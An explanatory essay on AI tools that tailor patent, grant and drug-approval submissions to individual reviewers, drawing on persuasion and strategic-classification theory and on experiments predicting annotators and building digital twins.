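# AI that tailors submissions to individual reviewers, and its effects on review institutions

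## How AI fits a submission to its reviewer

Tailoring means shaping a submission to the known or predicted preferences of whoever will judge it. Applicants did this long before computers, using experience and colleagues' gossip, and some now do it with AI. Suppose an examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejects a company's patent claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover, as obvious in light of two earlier patents. The rejection letter, called an office action, includes the examiner's name. The company's attorney types that name into an AI assistant connected to the database of Juristat, a patent analytics company. The assistant returns a profile showing how often the examiner allows applications, on which legal grounds the examiner usually rejects them, how interviews tend to turn out, and what happens on appeal. In Juristat's customer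 guide, *Getting Started with Juristat Data Layer MCP*, Christians suggests then asking the assistant where this rejection departs from the examiner's habits, whether it contains errors, and which two or three arguments are strongest. The attorney then writes a reply tailored to that examiner.

Juristat's *Solo Tier*, which gives one user figures on more than 20,000 examiners for $5,000 a year, is cheap by the standards of patent law. Solve Intelligence's patent software began offering the data in September 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Juristat and Solve Intelligence Partner to Bring Real USPTO Prosecution Data* (2026). In November, the law firm Xsensus arranged to connect its own generative AI tools to the data, according to IPWatchdog's *Xsensus Grounds Its GenAI Tools in Juristat's USPTO Prosecution Data* (2026). Both IPWatchdog items are press releases, and they establish that lawyers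 can get the data but not how much the data help.

The examiner is a gatekeeper, meaning a person or body whose approval an applicant needs. Peer reviewers, drug regulators and auditors are gatekeepers too. The patent office is the review institution, meaning the organisation and rules within which gatekeepers work. The attorney's assistant is applicant-side AI. Gatekeepers may also have reviewer-side AI, which reads, summarises or scores submissions for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced such a tool, Elsa, in June 2025. An AI reviewer is a language model that itself produces a review or a score, whichever side runs it.

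Institutions delegate judgement to individual reviewers mainly because nobody at the top could read every submission. The USPTO's director testified that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025 and ended the year with about 788,000 still unexamined (Squires, 2026). Each reviewer also knows less about the case than the applicant does. A patent examiner reads the claims, the description and any earlier documents a search finds, but doesn't see the laboratory notebooks or failed prototypes, and repeating the applicant's work would take nearly as much effort as doing it the first time. The institution therefore relies on a judgement of the invention that is based largely on the application document.

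The law leaves room for that judgement to vary. Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) note in *The Patent Lottery* that the Supreme Court deliberately kept the test for obviousness flexible, and that the USPTO assigns cases to examiners effectively at random within a technology area. They also cite earlier research which found that promotion left examiners less time per case and raised their grant rates, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. Two competent examiners can therefore reach different decisions on the same file, so an applicant can benefit from knowing which examiner has it.

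### From past decisions to a finished draft

The process begins with a collection of past decisions. Patent offices publish theirs. According to a 2026 feature in Pharmaceutical Technology, the drug-industry start-up Peer AI analyses how regulators responded to earlier applications, sorted by therapeutic area, type of submission and review committee. The University of Iowa built Grant Hawk from publicly available grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the feedback on them. According to the university's *How Grant Hawk works*, the collection includes both funded and unfunded proposals. Funded proposals alone would give little idea of why proposals fail.

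The applicant, or more often a vendor, uses these records to build a reviewer model, which is a statistical or AI model that predicts how a particular reviewer or group of reviewers will respond to a submission. The simplest reviewer model is a table of approval rates. A more ambitious one estimates P(approve | x, r), the probability that reviewer r will approve a submission with text x. The applicant then looks for the text that maximizes this probability at an acceptable cost. The actual merit of the invention, drug or research plan is not a variable in the model, so it counts only to the extent that it shows in the text and the reviewer responds to it.

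In one such model, Jang and colleagues define each simulated patent examiner by five numbers between 0 and 1, for strictness, breadth of claim reading, the evidence the examiner demands before combining two earlier documents, seniority and specialisation. These numbers go into the instructions of a language model, which works through an application in eight stages and returns a decision of grant, amend or reject. The team ran 14 such examiners on 100 cases that had gone to the USPTO's appeal board. With every trait at a neutral 0.5, the model returned "grant" or "amend" 41.6% of the time. Raising strictness alone to 0.85 cut this to 8.0%, while a profile that was lenient on several traits reached 99.5%.

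Some of this effect is built in, because the strict examiners had instructions to reject when in doubt. The experiment measured the size of the effect. The 14 profiles do not represent actual people. Jang and colleagues suggest using the method to assess risk before filing, but they concede that the simulated examiners are less accurate than human ones and warn against using them to prejudge any application. An applicant may well ignore the warning, because even a rough forecast is useful to someone who would otherwise have none.

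The next step is to draft the submission, which language models already do well enough for it to be routine work. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house counsel from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-drafted patent applications superior to human ones. Researchers have also moved from predicting whether an application will succeed to generating the correspondence, and *PatRe* (2026) is a benchmark for both the examiner's office actions and the applicant's rebuttals. To guide the draft, Christians suggests retrieving five to ten allowed applications with similar claims from the same examining unit and picking out the structures and phrases that succeeded there.

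The applicant then scores the draft against the reviewer model and revises it. Grant Hawk produces three critiques of a proposal, each from a simulated reviewer with different concerns, followed by a simulated panel discussion. It lists the problems most likely to lower reviewers' confidence and the revisions most likely to improve the chance of funding. Applicants supply about 15 journal articles, including some that support competing theories, to give the simulated panel the kind of knowledge a real one would have. The university says the tool does not predict funding outcomes. In patent work the scoring is more explicit. Juristat's *5 AI Prompts Patent Teams Can Actually Use* includes a prompt for three alternative replies to a rejection, each with its estimated likelihood of allowance, its cost and how much legal protection the applicant would give up.

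Grant Hawk takes up to five business days for a review. A company with its own reviewer model could revise and rescore a submission hundreds of times in an afternoon and keep the version that scores best. Rewriting alone can raise the scores that AI reviewers give.

AI can also help applicants decide on timing and venue. After a final rejection, an attorney can ask the assistant whether this examiner more often gives way when the applicant pays for another round of examination or when the applicant appeals. Interview timing matters more since October 2025, when the USPTO began crediting examiners for only one interview per application. The share of second and later interviews has since fallen from roughly 33% to 28 or 29%. Attorneys have responded by using examiner data to prepare harder for the first interview, according to *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst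 a Changing USPTO* by Juristat, which sells such data. Christians also recommends comparing the busiest examiners in a unit before filing to find the most favourable one. It is unclear how this helps an applicant if assignment within the unit is close to random. The comparison is more likely to help attorneys draft claims that would survive any of those examiners.

### Rules, panels and named people

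Some of these tools tailor a submission to the institution's rules. Duke University's Devil's Advocate, for instance, looks for compliance risks in a grant proposal and helps strengthen its narrative before submission, as the university's *Welcome to the Devil's Advocate Pilot* explains. Other tools tailor a submission to a division or panel. Grant Hawk targets an NIH review panel, and Peer AI targets a regulator's review committee. Juristat's examiner profile is narrower and targets a named examiner.

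Most products tailor submissions to the rules or to the division rather than to an individual reviewer, partly because applicants often do not know who will judge them. Some institutions ensure this by blinding, which can mean hiding the reviewer's identity from the applicant, the applicant's from the reviewer, or both. Rotation, which replaces an applicant's gatekeeper after a set period or number of cases, makes a profile of one person go out of date. A division also produces far more decisions than any of its members, which gives these products more data to use.

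The US Supreme Court is an exception on both counts, with nine known judges and decades of transcripts. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could predict what a specific justice would say next in oral argument. Most of the models covered more than 60% of the legal issues the real justices raised, but at a finer level of detail even the best covered no more than 41%. The simulated justices almost never posed hypothetical cases and were far too agreeable. When an advocate switched sides mid-argument, the models detected it less than 10% of the time. A lawyer who rehearses only against such a model will know what topics to expect but will be badly prepared for hostile questioning.

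How one judges tailoring depends on what the submission is tailored to. An applicant who follows the published rules has done what the institution asked. A panel's habits reflect both expertise, which deserves a response, and taste, which perhaps does not. Personal quirks probably account for more of a named individual's preferences, and the institution never meant them to be part of the test.

Applicants may also tailor submissions to software. Clinical Leader (2026) published advice that drug companies write filings "for both humans and machines" and simulate how an FDA algorithm would parse them. The law firm Goodwin (2025) asked whether applicants' and examiners' AI might one day negotiate patent claims, with the applicant's AI proposing amendments and the examiner's AI checking them against the law and earlier inventions.

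### Repair, presentation and concealment

AI can raise a submission's predicted chance of approval by repairing a real defect, presenting the same evidence better, or hiding or diluting a weakness. The difference is easiest to see in a safety case, which puts the whole burden of persuasion on the applicant because the system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four components: objectives that state what must hold for the system to count as safe enough, arguments for why those objectives hold, evidence for the arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which all of this is valid. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer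 examines it, and a board or regulator decides, though a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. A defeater is a reason that would undermine a claim or an inference in the case.

Suppose a company wants permission to run a driverless forklift in warehouses where people walk. In its safety case, the company claims that the forklift always stops in time, and it cites braking tests as evidence. The company's reviewer model predicts that the assessor will ask about wet floors near the loading doors. This is a good question, because wet floors are a possible defeater for the claim.

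Suppose the company has never tested the forklift's braking on wet concrete. It runs 200 trials, and in 30 of them the forklift stops too late. It lowers the speed limit near the doors, repeats the trials without a failure and reports both sets of results. This repair makes the warehouse safer. Suppose instead that the company had already run the wet trials, with good results, but had reported them in an appendix that few people would open. It moves them next to the claim about braking. The forklift is no safer than before, but the assessor can now see the evidence that it is safe.

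In the remaining version, the company knows about the 30 failures and does not change the forklift. It pools the wet-floor trials with 1,800 successful stops on dry floors and reports that the forklift failed to stop in time in 1.5% of 2,000 trials. The failure rate on wet floors alone is 15%. Every number in the document is correct, but the assessor is now less likely to ask how often the forklift fails on wet floors.

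All three responses came from the same accurate prediction about the reviewer, and a reviewer model might score each as an improvement. The model cannot tell them apart because it works only from the text and the likely reaction to it. The same is true of advice like Grant Hawk's. If a tool reports that a paragraph will lower reviewers' confidence, the researcher can run another experiment or soften the paragraph. A reasonable test is whether the reviewer, shown both drafts and everything the researcher knew, would have preferred to receive the later one. Repair and better presentation pass this test, but the pooled figure fails it.

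### Sound advocacy or a weaker test

Defenders of tailoring can point out that advocates have always studied their audience. ABA Journal's *Neal Katyal draws criticism over TED Talk revealing AI use* reports that the lawyer Neal Katyal used an AI system to prepare for his challenge to President Trump's tariffs before the Supreme Court in November 2025. Harvey AI had built the system from 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions. Law firms that can afford it already hire former judges for rehearsals, and Zhang and colleagues see AI as a way to give something similar to lawyers who cannot. The Supreme Court scholar Mitu Gulati found the episode reassuring because, in his view, a model can find patterns only in justices who reason consistently.

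Repeated rejection also wastes time. Jiang and Ng, in *Tech Overview*, say they built their free AI paper reviewer after one of them spoke to a student whose paper had been rejected six times in three years, with feedback arriving roughly every six months. In drug approval, the delays affect patients. Pharmaceutical Technology cites a 2014 FDA study in which half of new drug applications failed at the first attempt, and those that succeeded after resubmission took a median of 435 more days. According to the article, many such rejections have less to do with the data than with how companies present them. It gives no figure, and the argument suits a company that sells help with presentation. Still, if even a modest share of rejections happen for this reason, good drafting would save those applicants a year and their reviewers a second reading.

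When AI tailors submissions to reviewers, their approval may stop tracking merit. In Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback*, a legal commentator, Epps, said Katyal's talk sounded like a claim to have manipulated the justices. That may be unfair to Katyal, since opposing counsel and nine sceptical judges were there to expose a bad argument. Patent examiners and safety assessors often work without an opposing side. Their approval is informative because weak submissions tend to look weak to them, and it becomes less informative when applicants can easily find and remove the signs of weakness without fixing the weakness itself. Even before applicants had such tools, critics objected that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review effectively, an objection Buhl and colleagues acknowledge.

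How serious the problem is depends on how much of the tailoring fixes flaws in submissions and how much hides them. Approval rates rise in both cases, so one would have to look at later outcomes, such as whether the patent survives in court, whether other laboratories can replicate the result, or whether the forklift stops on a wet floor.

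## What economic theory predicts

An applicant can raise its approval rate without hiding anything, by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full result. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why, and revises her estimate of guilt by Bayes's rule. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she is at least 50% sure. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants, but under the investigation that maximizes convictions, she convicts 60%.

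The same numbers apply to product approval. Suppose that 30 of every 100 products are safe, that nobody can tell which ones without a test, and that the reviewer approves a product when she is at least 50% confident that it is safe. The company picks a test, perhaps a short trial in mild conditions, that all 30 safe products and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. Half of the 60 products that pass are safe, so a pass makes the reviewer exactly 50% confident, and she approves all 60.

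The reviewer has made no reasoning error. Bayes's rule requires only that her possible beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The company can choose how to spread her beliefs around that average. It gains nothing by raising her confidence above the threshold, because an approval at 90% confidence is worth no more to it than one at 50%. In general, if a share p of products is safe and the reviewer's threshold is t, with t above p, the company can get approval for a share p/t of its products.

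The reviewer gains nothing from this evidence, because at exactly 50% confidence she would do as well to reject. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) describes this as a common feature of such models and points out that the receiver of the evidence would commit to a stricter threshold if she could. If the reviewer committed to requiring 75% confidence, the company would have to use a test that only one in seven unsafe products would pass, and she would approve 40 products, 10 of them unsafe. But this commitment is hard to keep, because at 60% confidence she would still want to approve.

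### When the applicant does not know the standard

Now suppose the company no longer knows the reviewer's threshold when it chooses its test. Half the reviewers have a threshold of 0.5 and half have a threshold of 0.75. If the company designs the test for the lenient reviewers, 60 products in 100 pass, but only the lenient reviewers accept a pass, so an average of 30 are approved. If it designs the test for the strict reviewers, 40 pass and both kinds of reviewer approve them. The company therefore designs for the strict reviewers, and the 40 approved products include all 30 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones.

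Now suppose the company has a reviewer model that reveals the threshold. It runs the same test as before for a strict reviewer, but switches to the easier test for a lenient one, who then approves 60 of every 100 products, 30 of them unsafe. On average, reviewers now approve 50 of every 100 products, 20 of them unsafe. All the additional approvals go to unsafe products, because the safe ones were already being approved.

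With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, the result is very different. A test designed for the lenient reviewer lets 75 products in 100 pass, and half the reviewers accept a pass, which gives 37.5 approvals on average. A test designed for the strict reviewer gives only 33.3 approvals. The company therefore does better with the lenient reviewer's test, and the strict reviewer rejects everything, including the safe products. If the company knows which reviewer it has, it runs a much harder test for the strict one, which only one in 21 unsafe products passes. She then approves all the safe products and few others.

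| Thresholds | Does the company know which applies? | All approvals | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.75 | No | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | Yes | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | No | 37.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | Yes | 54.2% | 30% | 24.2% |

In the second example, knowing the reviewer adds about 16.7 percentage points of approvals, and 15 of those points are safe products.

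The result flips because the uninformed company designs for a different reviewer in each case. When the two kinds of reviewer are equally common, it designs for the strict one only if her threshold is less than twice the lenient one's. It therefore designs for the strict reviewer in the first example, where the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, and for the lenient one in the second, where they are 0.4 and 0.9. In the first example, the lenient reviewer benefits from the company's ignorance because she receives stronger evidence than she requires. In the second, the strict reviewer receives evidence too weak for her to use. Rotation or blinding that hid reviewers' standards would therefore reduce unsafe approvals in the first case and mostly block safe products in the second. More generally, if a share q of reviewers is strict, the company designs for them when the strict threshold is below the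 lenient one divided by (1 − q). Adding strict reviewers to the pool thus makes the lenient ones more likely to benefit from the company's ignorance.

The second result is an improvement only for someone who thinks the reviewer's threshold was too high. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.9 treats one unsafe approval as cancelling out nine safe ones. With the tailored test she approves exactly nine safe products for each unsafe one, so by her own standard she is no better off than when she rejected everything.

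If the company asked reviewers what their standards are, a lenient reviewer in the first example would do best to claim to be strict, because the harder test gives her better evidence. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this. If the receiver can only accept or refuse, and the payoffs are linear in quality, any outcome a sender can achieve by tailoring the evidence to what receivers report about themselves can also be achieved with a single experiment for everyone. A reviewer model built from past decisions avoids this problem because it does not depend on the reviewer's answer, so it is more valuable to an applicant than any questionnaire would be.

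Kolotilin and colleagues also derive the sender's best policy when standards vary continuously and remain private. For many common distributions of standards, including the bell curve, the sender should reveal quality exactly below a cut-off and group everything above it into one favourable category. A company doing this would give full details of its poor products and report only that the others had passed. If every receiver becomes more reluctant to accept, the cut-off rises and the sender discloses more. An institution with a reputation for toughness may therefore get better information as well as fewer weak submissions.

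These calculations assume that the applicant at least knows how common each standard is. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) studies a sender who knows only the average standard and plans for the worst distribution consistent with it. Such a sender would presumably gain the most from seeing a reviewer's record.

An applicant who meets the same reviewer repeatedly can also learn her standard by trial and error. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a receiver who gives new evidence too little weight, by an amount the sender does not know. The sender sees only the receiver's decisions. Evidence that is stronger than necessary slightly reduces the sender's payoff, but evidence that is even slightly too weak fails to persuade the receiver. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with strong evidence and weakens it in steps until the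 receiver refuses. It then returns to the last level that worked and continues in much smaller steps.

The total loss from not knowing the receiver at first grows only with log log T, where T is the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million raises log log T by about a third. The loss from ordinary binary search, which keeps halving the range of possible values, grows with log T, which doubles over the same span. If applicants behaved this way, a reviewer would tend to get her best evidence early in the relationship.

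Pan and colleagues find that the receiver can gain or lose when the sender knows how she weighs evidence, as in the two examples above. In their example, a receiver who gives evidence a fifth of its proper weight has an expected payoff of 1/3 if the sender knows this and zero if the sender thinks she is unbiased. If she gives evidence a third of its proper weight, her expected payoff is 0.25 if the sender knows this and 0.30 if the sender thinks she is unbiased.

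### Changing what the reviewer measures

In the persuasion models, the applicant chooses the evidence but cannot change the product or its appearance. Often it is easier to change whatever the reviewer uses as a sign of quality. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books. The paper states the general principle, Goodhart's law, as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure."

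Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game. An institution (Jury) publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. An applicant (Contestant) sees the rule and may change its features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected gains by changing whenever the cost of getting accepted is below 2. The institution wants to classify applicants by what they were before any changes.

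Suppose that submissions score from 0 to 10, that applicants deserve approval if their honest score is above 6, and that approval is worth 2 to an applicant while each extra point of polish costs 1. If the institution sets the pass mark at 6, everyone with an honest score above 4 will polish their way to approval. If it raises the pass mark to 8, only applicants with honest scores above 6 will find it worthwhile to reach it, and every decision will be correct. However, those between 6 and 8 will have to pay for polish that serves no other purpose. So a measure can remain useful despite Goodhart's law if the institution can predict how much gaming will occur and allow for it. Hardt and colleagues tested a method for doing this on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost of gaming was badly estimated.

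If AI lowers the cost of adaptation enough, this correction would require a pass mark above the top of the scale. At a cost of 0.4 per point, for example, applicants can raise their scores by five points, so the institution would need a pass mark of 11 on a scale that ends at 10. With the pass mark at 10, everyone with an honest score above 5 gets through. At a cost of 0.1, everyone gets through regardless of their honest score. Unequal access causes problems even when AI reduces the cost by less. If the cost per point is 0.5 for applicants with AI and 1 for those without it, a pass mark of 8 admits AI users with honest scores as low as 4, while a pass mark of 10 excludes deserving applicants without AI whose honest scores are between 6 and 8.

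The effect also depends on how AI changes the effort that real improvement requires. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who can either manipulate their features or improve their qualifications. When improvement is hard enough, every applicant who acts chooses manipulation. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), which studies applicants who ask a language model where to direct their effort, assumes that features that cause merit are harder to change than those that do not. This assumption fits the driverless forklift, since AI can rewrite the section on braking in seconds but cannot run 200 trials on wet concrete. It fits less well when the submission is mostly software or data analysis, because AI may make real improvement easy too.

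Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy can also exclude deserving applicants. In the earlier example, where the pass mark is 8 and each added point has a cost of 1, suppose that applicants estimate the pass mark as 7.8. Those with honest scores between 6 and 7.8 polish their submissions only up to 7.8, and those between 7.8 and 8 change nothing. The institution rejects all of them, so an error of 0.2 in the estimate shuts out every deserving applicant with an honest score between 6 and 8.

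In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call the resulting increase in the institution's error rate the price of opacity. They show that it can be large even when applicants estimate the rule well. It can also be negative, because applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the institution's. In experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. An accurate model of the reviewer would help such people if they could afford it.

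A rule may also affect how hard gaming is later. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that makes decisions in two stages and knows that its first rule will change how hard its second is to game, but doesn't know by how much. A patent office might face this problem if becoming stricter led vendors to build better drafting tools.

### Effort as a sign of quality

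A reviewer can learn about an applicant's strength from a well-written application, even if she doesn't value the writing itself, because writing well takes effort and may take strong applicants less. This is the idea behind Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, in which education can demonstrate ability because able people acquire it more easily. A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if the weak ones would rather go without approval than do the work needed to imitate it.

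Suppose that being recognized as strong is worth 12 hours of work to any applicant, and that each unit of quality in the written submission takes a weak applicant 4 hours and a strong one 2. Three units are enough to deter imitation, because they would take the weak applicant the full 12 hours. The strong applicant spends 6. Now suppose that AI reduces the time per unit to 1.5 hours for the weak applicant and 1 for the strong one. Deterring imitation then takes eight units, and the strong applicant spends 8 hours. The strong applicant's total rises because AI has reduced the weak applicant's time per unit by a larger proportion. If writing took no time at all, the quality of a submission could not distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates that case for hiring.

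Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, adds vendors who design and price the tools. Weak applicants start using AI at a lower level of document quality than strong ones, so over some range they can produce a better document at lower cost than a strong applicant who still works by hand. A strong applicant may then need a very large improvement to stand out. If that costs more than recognition is worth, strong and weak applicants submit the same thing, and the gatekeeper cannot tell them apart. When a tool gives weak applicants more help, strong ones must buy more assistance to stay ahead, so a vendor can profit from such a tool even when applicants and gatekeepers would together be better off without it.

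The remedy in Vaccari's model is to require evidence for which AI is a poor substitute, such as a supervised work trial. For the forklift, this might be a braking trial on wet concrete with the assessor present. If the institution can demand enough such evidence to deter weak applicants, it can tell them apart from strong ones however AI changes the written submissions. But a smaller increase in checking can backfire. In some cases, raising the minimum level of verification leads a monopoly vendor to switch from serving strong applicants to serving weak ones, leaving the gatekeeper with less information than before.

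### Where real reviewers depart from the models

The reviewer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows which test the applicant chose. That is a fair approximation for drug trials, because companies must submit the design to the FDA in advance. But a peer reviewer or safety assessor usually sees only the tests that the applicant decided to report. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.9 might mistake the easy test, which three in seven unsafe products pass, for a perfect one. She would then approve 60 products in 100 instead of 33, and half of those 60 would be unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the applicant a larger gain than their model does, but the proof applies only to rational reviewers. Approval rates can therefore exceed those in the table when reviewers misunderstand where the evidence came from.

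Applicants also often know more than the company in the Bayesian persuasion model, which does not know whether its product is safe when it designs the test. The forklift company that pooled its results, for example, already knew about the 30 failures. When an applicant has such private knowledge, its choice of an easy test is a clue, and an alert assessor would ask why it had avoided a harder one.

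In this theory, an applicant that tunes its evidence perfectly leaves the reviewer exactly at her threshold, so one unfavourable answer to a question would change her decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge in their example would gain from even a small amount of further information. An applicant that expects questions therefore has reason to provide more than the minimum evidence, and a reviewer with no time to ask questions loses that benefit.

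Many reviewers, such as patent examiners, can request changes as well as approve or reject. Kolotilin and colleagues' proof that asking reviewers about their standards is useless no longer holds when there are more than two possible decisions. Applicants also learn something about the reviewer from each request for changes, and they can use it when revising the same submission.

Real reviewers' standards vary with workload, mood and, as research on patent examiners' promotions suggests, seniority. This makes a profile of a reviewer less reliable, and an applicant who is unsure of it has reason to err towards stronger evidence, as Pan and colleagues' sender does. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the standard assumption that applicants know the rule perfectly and respond optimally, and cites evidence that people sometimes spend effort changing their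 features in the wrong direction. Applicant-side AI is likely to make such mistakes rarer, so strategic classification may come to describe applicants better than it did when it was first proposed.

The theory's assumptions about institutions may become less realistic over the same period. Hardt and colleagues assume that the institution knows the cost of gaming and sets its pass mark accordingly. An individual reviewer seldom knows how much easier polishing a submission has become, and may keep using a standard she learned when it was harder. If she keeps her pass mark at 6 while the cost of raising a score by one point falls from 1 to 0.4, she goes from approving everyone with an honest score above 4 to approving everyone above 1.

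## Experiments on predicting and persuading individuals

In the theoretical examples, the company's reviewer model was never wrong about the reviewer's threshold, but real reviewer models make mistakes. Even an accurate model is of little use for drafting unless a submission tailored to the reviewer would do better with her than a good general one. Researchers have usually studied prediction and persuasion separately, and mostly with annotators and survey participants rather than gatekeepers.

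### Predicting an annotator's choices

Annotators who compare pieces of text do something like a reviewer's job, though with less at stake. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 professional annotators who read short conversations and compared two possible AI replies to each. One task was to choose the more helpful reply and the other was to choose the more harmless one, with ties allowed in both. Ten annotators did both tasks. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task, for a total of 4,200.

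The software logged the annotators' clicks, scrolling and pauses while they worked, and afterwards they watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they had reached each judgement. For every annotator and task, the researchers kept 60 judgements for testing and drew examples from the other 40. They showed a language model one, two, four or eight of these examples, with or without the logs and the spoken reasoning, followed by a new pair of replies. The model first predicted whether the annotator would express a preference and, if so, which reply they would choose.

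He and colleagues recommend a set-up that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples and the spoken reasoning. It correctly predicted 58.1% of the harmlessness judgements and 55.8% of the helpfulness judgements, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model with no information about the annotator. Random guessing among three answers would be correct 33.3% of the time. The paper's headline result is the gain of 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness, but across all 64 combinations of model, data and number of examples that the researchers tried, the average gain was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

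The kind of data mattered more than the choice of model. These are the average accuracies for each kind:

| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Past judgements only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgements, logs and spoken reasoning | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Past judgements and spoken reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |

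The logs took no extra effort to collect, but they often made the predictions worse, probably because it is hard to infer what a person values from clicks and pauses. The spoken reasoning improved the predictions most, but it took each annotator about five minutes per item, compared with less than a minute for the judgement itself.

Some of the improvement was specific to the individual. When the researchers gave the model examples from a different annotator, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. But a much simpler method, which always predicts the annotator's most common answer, much as a table of approval rates would, did about as well as the average set-up. The recommended set-up scored higher, though comparing the best of 64 combinations with the simpler method favours the AI.

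Much of what the models learned may have been how often people abstain. In 43.9% of the harmlessness comparisons, annotators said that neither reply was better. Models predicted this answer 1 or 2% of the time without examples and 10 to 20% of the time with them.

The hardest cases were those in which an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the same item. The models gave the annotator's actual answer in about 36% of these cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. He and colleagues note that always predicting the majority view would score zero.

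Across all cases with a majority, the majority view matched the individual's answer 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness. These figures are somewhat inflated because each majority includes the individual's own vote. Still, the gap between them and the models' accuracy is large enough to suggest that an applicant would learn more from an accurate forecast of the typical reviewer than from these models' guesses about a particular one.

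All four models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones were available when the paper appeared. Research on digital twins provides better evidence on whether stronger models would fix the problem, because several groups in that field have tried newer ones.

### Digital twins

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses so that it can answer new questions as that person would. A reviewer model of a named examiner is a digital twin used only to predict how that examiner would assess submissions.

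Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built AI twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and put the same questions to the twins. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts such as age, education and party scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and the real ones averaged only about 0.20. Replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help.

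A score of 0.748 looks respectable because most people give fairly similar answers to most questions. Suppose some papers at a conference average 3 out of 10 and others average 7, and no reviewer strays more than a point from a paper's average. A model that always predicts the paper's average will never be off by more than a point, even though it uses no information about individual reviewers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires and warns that a low average error does not by itself show that a model can predict individuals.

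Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of the apparent accuracy comes from this. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on this question + noise

To separate noise, people's general tendencies and their particular views, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variation around the average answers, general tendency for 6.4% and particular views for 54.8%. The language model captured about a tenth of the variation in particular views, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer was more accurate than using the model's "twin" of each person.

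A reviewer's general tendency is how strict they are. This probably matters more for gatekeepers than the 6.4% suggests, because survey questions cover unrelated subjects, whereas a patent examiner answers much the same question in every case. Particular views would include an examiner's reluctance to accept a certain kind of evidence. For these views, the results suggest that an applicant who can find the examiner's earlier decisions on nearly the same issue has an advantage over one who has a detailed portrait of the examiner as a person.

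A company with records of many reviewers has a further advantage because it can learn from how other people answered the same question. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on other participants' answers. It explained 9.0% and 15.4% of the variation around the averages in two datasets, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language model, which had no such answers to learn from. Training language models on human answers made the spread of simulated answers much more like the human spread in one dataset, but it made the models worse at matching particular people in both datasets where the researchers could test this. A panel of simulated reviewers may therefore have convincingly varied opinions and still predict the actual panel's opinions poorly.

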